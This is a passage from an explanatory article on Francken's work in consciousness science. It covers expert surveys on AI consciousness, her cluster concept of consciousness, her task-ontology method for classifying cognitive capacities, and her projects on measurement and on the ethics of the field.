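Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) describe the result accurately in the literature review of *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In the discussion, however, they list it among earlier findings that experts think AI is probably not conscious now but could be later. Francken's question did not separate current machines from future ones, so the answers cannot support the claim about current AI. The philosophers' poll supports both parts of the claim, because it included a separate question about current systems, and 82% of philosophers rejected or leaned against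 the idea that these were conscious.

### What later polls add

In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts from fields including AI, philosophy, forecasting and the study of "digital minds", which they define as computer systems capable of subjective experience.

| Group | Year | Question | Result |
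|---|---|---|---|
| 166 consciousness researchers | 2018–2019 | Could machines have consciousness, now or in the future? | 67% said definitely or probably yes |
| More than 1,000 philosophers | 2020 | Are some future AI systems conscious? | 39% accepted or leaned towards yes, 27% no |
| 582 AI researchers | 2024 | How likely is AI with subjective experience by 2100? | Median 70% |
| 67 experts on digital minds and related fields | 2025 | How likely is it that digital minds are possible in principle? | Median 90% |
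| The same 67 experts | 2025 | How likely is it that someone will create them by 2100? | Median 65% |

These numbers do not form a trend, because the polls of consciousness researchers and philosophers reported the share of people who gave each answer, while the two later surveys asked each person for a probability and reported the median. A median of 70% means that half the AI researchers gave that figure or a higher one, not that 70% of them expect conscious AI. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's manuscript *AI and Consciousness* (2026) mistakenly presents the AI researchers' median probabilities of 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100 as shares of researchers.

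The question about possibility in principle is closest to Francken's. The experts' median answer to it was 25 points higher than their median answer about what will happen by 2100, so asking "could" instead of "will" makes a large difference. This difference may also explain why only 39% of philosophers said yes. They had to say whether some future systems are conscious, and a philosopher who expects people to avoid building such systems could say no. The 90% came from people who study digital minds, who probably took the possibility seriously before they chose the subject, so that sample has its own selection problem.

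The AI researchers put the chance that an AI system already had subjective experience in 2024 at 1%. Their median estimate of the chance that people could tell if a system had it was 60%.

### Does the field still disagree?

Experiments since the survey have not settled the matter. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of both global workspace theory and integrated information theory, published a test of the two theories against each other. The two sides agreed on their predictions beforehand, and the team recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at pictures and letters. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as an image was visible, but the researchers did not find this. Global workspace theory predicted a burst of activity in the front of the brain when the image disappeared, and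 they mostly did not find that either. Some of each theory's other predictions were correct, and neither side abandoned its theory.

The most important disagreement for machine consciousness is over whether running the right computations is enough, or whether consciousness requires a living body or some other biological material. Dreksler and colleagues find no consensus on this. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth, a co-author of Francken's survey, questions the assumption that computation is sufficient and gives reasons to doubt that AI is, or could be, conscious. He has also said that it would be unwise to dismiss the possibility altogether.

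Francken does not seem to have taken a public position on whether machines could be conscious. The 2022 paper reports the respondents' answers to that question but not her own.

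## How does Francken propose to define and measure consciousness and other capacities?

Francken and Slors wrote their 2023 book *Bewustzijn* to bring together what philosophers and neuroscientists have learned about consciousness. In an interview about the book, which the Institute for Advanced Study in Amsterdam published in English, Francken points out that people use the word "conscious" in ways that seem to conflict. They call someone conscious for responding properly to their surroundings, but they also apply the word to a daydreamer who responds to nothing. Francken thinks theories of consciousness should allow for both meanings.

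### More than one thing

Francken says that a definition both fields could accept would treat consciousness as a cluster concept. Philosophers usually use this term for a concept that involves several features but doesn't require every case to have all of them. "Game" is an example, since most games have several players and a winner, but patience has one player and nobody wins at catch.

Francken compares consciousness to a puzzle. One piece is how an experience feels, another is the ability to act on information from different senses, and a third is the way people continuously adapt to their surroundings. The comparison is slightly misleading, because a puzzle is incomplete without all its pieces, but a daydreamer is conscious while adapting to very little.

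If consciousness is a cluster, there may be no single brain process that produces it. Researchers can still ask about one piece at a time, such as which processes combine sight and sound. Francken says most philosophers and neuroscientists are looking for a "holy grail", and she expects real progress only "when we stop talking about the consciousness", with the stress on "the". She wants researchers to keep studying consciousness but stop assuming it is one thing.

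At a public discussion with Slors and the journalist Michael Pollan in March 2026, Francken also said that neuroscientists who study consciousness "work with different ideas" of what it is, according to Radboud Reflects' *Michael Pollan* (2026). Slors called the science of consciousness "a mess" and the philosophy worse.

### Does this change the subject?

One could object that Francken's puzzle has one hard piece and several easier ones. A scientist might explain how the brain combines information from the senses and adapts to its surroundings, and still not know why any of this feels like something. Francken says philosophers and neuroscientists must at least share the question of what consciousness does. But a philosopher who thinks experience is more than what it does would not accept starting there. Two-thirds of the respondents to Francken's survey thought an explanation of functions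 would leave something out.

Philosophers ask how consciousness can arise at all from biochemical processes, and neuroscientists ask why people are aware of some impressions and not others. Francken and Slors argue in the book that the answers to these questions, which many people keep apart, affect each other because the methods of neuroscience contain philosophical assumptions.

One such assumption is that people's reports show what they experience. If people can experience things they can't report, researchers who rely on reports to find the neural correlates of consciousness may identify the wrong brain activity. So a view about what consciousness is can change what an experiment shows. The reverse influence is harder to see, because a discovery about which impressions become conscious doesn't obviously explain why there is experience at all.

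Slors has since taught a course in which this was an open question. The announcement, Radboud Reflects' *Awareness; The hard problem* (2025), includes the question of whether knowing what consciousness does could eventually lead to knowing what it is. The teachers and students spent the last session discussing whether the problem of subjective experience can be solved.

Francken says the book isn't meant to persuade readers of a particular view of consciousness. But the cluster concept is itself such a view, and supporters of integrated information theory, who take consciousness to be a single property, would reject it.

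### Sorting the tasks first

Francken's most detailed proposal, set out in her September 2025 preprint *How to build a cognitive ontology*, is about cognitive capacities in general. It starts from the fact that researchers use several tasks to study one capacity and often use one task to study several capacities. For instance, they use the Wisconsin card-sorting task to test both working memory (holding information in mind for a short time) and switching between tasks.

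Francken wants concepts that are broader than those of operationalism, which ties each concept to a single task, but narrower than "working memory". That term covers everything from repeating a phone number to sorting cards, and researchers combine results that don't belong together. How fine the distinctions should be depends on the purpose. Someone studying how memory works in the brain may need different distinctions from a doctor who wants to predict how a patient's Alzheimer's disease will progress.

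Francken proposes a task ontology, in which researchers group tasks by similarity before deciding which capacities the groups measure. She illustrates the method with hypothetical groupings of five working memory tests.

| Task | What the participant does | Final group in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Forward digit span | Repeats a list of digits in order | Maintenance |
| Delayed match to sample | Sees an item, waits, and picks it out again | Maintenance |
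| Backward digit span | Repeats a list of digits in reverse | Manipulation |
| n-back | Watches a series of items and responds when one matches the item a set number of places earlier | Manipulation |
| Wisconsin card sorting | Sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning | Manipulation |

Researchers begin by building a database of papers on working memory and listing every task in them. They then group the tasks several times, using a different criterion each time. In the example, one grouping follows the tasks' history in the scientific literature and produces three groups. Another uses the similarity of the brain activity the tasks produce. A third uses memory researchers' ratings of how alike the tasks are and produces two groups. Other studies might use clinical information or evidence about how children develop.

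The third step is to combine these groupings, giving more weight to the criteria that matter most for the purpose. Francken's example is about brain research, so brain data and expert ratings count for more than history, and the result is two groups. Researchers then test whether the grouping serves their purpose. They name the groups only in the last step. Francken suggests "working memory maintenance" for the tasks that mainly require people to hold information, and "working memory manipulation" for those that require them to change or update it.

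### What could show that a grouping is wrong?

Francken leaves the statistical procedure for setting the weights to future research, but the choice of weights can affect which tasks are grouped together. Suppose researchers score the similarity of card sorting and backward digit span from 0 to 1, and get 0.2 from the tasks' history, 0.8 from brain activity and 0.7 from the experts. With equal weights, the average is about 0.57. If history counts for half and the other two for a quarter each, it drops to about 0.48. A team that groups tasks scoring above 0.5 would group these two with the first set of weights but not the second. Francken says the weights should fit the purpose, but two teams with the same purpose could still disagree about them.

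She also leaves open how to evaluate the result. A doctor can compare groupings of memory tests by how well they predict which patients will get worse. In basic research, though, the aim is to explain working memory, and whether an explanation succeeds depends partly on what one takes working memory to be.

As a pluralist, Francken accepts that clinical and basic research may need different categories, and that Western and non-Western psychology may too. Her pluralism also means that researchers have to validate a category by justifying why certain tasks belong together in a particular context, rather than by showing that it corresponds to a process in the brain.

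A realist such as Khalidi might call this relativism, because it seems to let researchers use whatever categories suit them. Francken replies with her three objections to realism. But these objections don't explain how a classification made for a purpose could be mistaken, which a critic of relativism would want to know.

Francken says that the criteria researchers use to build a classification also establish its validity. A team that chose poor criteria could then defend its categories by citing those same criteria. Testing the classification in practice might expose the mistake, so her method may need this step most, though it is the one she has developed least.

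The method also relies on the old categories at the start, because researchers find the tasks by looking for papers on "working memory", even though *How to build a cognitive ontology* says the method does not presuppose a list of capacities. A test that nobody has called a working-memory test will never enter the analysis. The method can therefore split working memory in two, but it could show that working memory and attention belong together only if someone had decided to collect the tasks for both. The experts who rate the tasks have presumably also learned to think in the existing categories.

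### Burnston's more radical version

In *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, the philosopher Daniel Burnston raises a similar problem about databases such as Neurosynth. These combine brain scans from many studies and label each one with the capacity it was supposed to measure. Some neuroscientists hope that patterns in the databases will show how to revise the list of capacities. Burnston argues that they can't, because the analysis already relies on the existing list.

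Burnston also thinks neuroscientists should classify tasks, but goes further than Francken. Burnston argues that behaviour is explained by how the brain processes information during a particular task, not by capacities such as memory and attention. There need not be a fact about which capacity the person was using. On this view, words like "memory" are useful only as hints about which differences between tasks might affect how the brain processes information.

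Francken returns to capacities in her last step because she wants neuroscience to explain what people can do in everyday life. Someone who keeps forgetting appointments wants to know what is wrong with their memory, and they can't learn that from a classification of laboratory tasks. Burnston avoids the risk of misnaming a group of tasks, but this makes it harder to say what an experiment means for that person.

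The basic idea is older than both proposals. The philosopher Carrie Figdor argued in 2011 that a good classification of capacities depends on a good classification of tasks, and that it should stay neutral about how mental and neural processes relate. Francken mainly adds the procedure for combining several criteria and adjusting them to a purpose.

### Back to consciousness

Francken presented task ontologies at the ASSC conference in July 2025 as a way to deal with the variety of methods, tasks and measures in the field. The day before her talk, she wrote that the conference gave a great overview of them, but that their variety made it hard to integrate the studies.

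In the dispute over hidden primes, for example, a task ontology could include both tests of awareness (telling the primes apart and reporting whether one saw them) along with many others. It would compare the tests' histories, the brain activity associated with them and experts' judgements of how similar they are. If the two tests fell into different groups, researchers would have a reason not to treat a result from one as refuting a result from the other. They still wouldn't know which test better measured experience, because knowing that two tests differ doesn't establish what either one measures.

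BAMΞ's *Measurement Theory Sprint* (2026) is a programme of talks and workshops run from Bamberg in Germany. Its organisers want to find out whether one mathematical theory could cover the many ways of measuring consciousness. The programme lists Francken as an invited speaker, with a talk called "From Fragmentation to Integration in Consciousness Science".

Psychology went through something similar. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether psychologists could measure anything, and a majority strongly rejected the idea. Psychologists responded by developing their own theories of measurement. According to the best known, representational measurement theory, numbers measure something when the relations between the numbers match the relations between the things. Lengths pass this test, because two rods laid end to end are as long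 as the sum of their separate lengths. Ratings of visibility may not pass it, because someone who rates an image 4 doesn't obviously see it twice as well as someone who rates it 2.

A task ontology might help show whether the existing tests are similar enough for one theory of this kind to cover them all, but it would not supply the theory itself.

### The measurement toolbox

Francken's project "Measurement matters" aims to develop a toolbox for neuroscientists and to better understand what measurement is, particularly in neuroscience. NIAS explains that researchers study concepts like consciousness with many techniques, in people and in animals such as mice, and often get conflicting results. The toolbox is meant to be flexible enough for other sciences too. Task ontologies seem like an obvious tool to include, although the project description does not mention them.

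Part of Francken's plan is to learn from fields that have dealt with measurement problems for longer. In her 2023 lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study, *The Neural Mechanisms of What?*, she asked researchers from other disciplines whether their field recognises the measurement problem and what it does about it.

One of Francken's examples is unemployment, and neuroscientists might learn from how economists measure it. Official figures usually leave out people who want a job but have stopped looking for one. If a government started counting them, the unemployment rate would rise without anyone losing a job. Economists can deal with this by publishing several rates and saying what each includes. Neuroscientists also describe their tasks, but readers of a conclusion about "working memory" can easily miss that another task might have given a different result.

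So far, the work on measurement seems to have produced mainly meetings and contacts between fields. Francken (2024) lists the results of her fellowship at the Institute for Advanced Study, including a reading club, a film screening and discussion about measurement and mental disorders, a paper for a special issue, and a plan for a book of interviews with scientists. She and Riet van Bork, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, also organised a two-day workshop that led to a network of people working on measurement in different disciplines.

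In May 2026 Francken organised another session, announced in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Beyond the Numbers* (2026). The speakers were Femke Truijens, who studies the limits of measuring mental health with numbers, Aline Potiron, who works on race in microbiome research in Latin America, and Berend van der Kolk, who studies how organisations measure performance. The harm a poor measure can do is easier to see in these subjects than in a digit-span test. An employer might use a poor measure to judge staff, or a doctor might use one to decide who needs treatment.

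### Can the science of consciousness be neutral?

Measuring consciousness has moral consequences too. *The Scientific Study of Consciousness Cannot and Should Not Be Morally Neutral* (Mazor, Brown and colleagues, 2023), which Francken wrote with 14 others, starts from the link between consciousness and moral status, which is how much a creature's interests count when others decide how to treat it. If scientists found that an animal could feel pain, that would matter for law and ethics as well as science.

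Mazor and colleagues argue that this link may put implicit pressure on researchers to choose projects or interpret results in ways that justify how society already behaves. This could happen without dishonesty. Researchers have to decide how much evidence they need before they conclude that an animal feels pain, and a very high standard makes existing farming and laboratory practices look more acceptable. Mazor and colleagues call on researchers to discuss the ethical consequences of what they already know and to consider more openly how ideology and ethics affect research.

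It also identifies a conflict in animal experiments. The more valuable an animal is as a model for studying consciousness, the harder it is to justify harming it for that research. A mouse without experiences would raise fewer moral concerns but would also be a poor model of human experience.

Someone who weighs harms against benefits could reply that a better model is also likely to produce more useful results, so the case for the experiment may become stronger along with the case against it. The cluster concept suggests another reply, that an animal might be a good model of how the brain combines information from different senses even if it had little capacity to suffer. This second reply wouldn't apply to research on pain, where an animal that couldn't suffer would be of little use.
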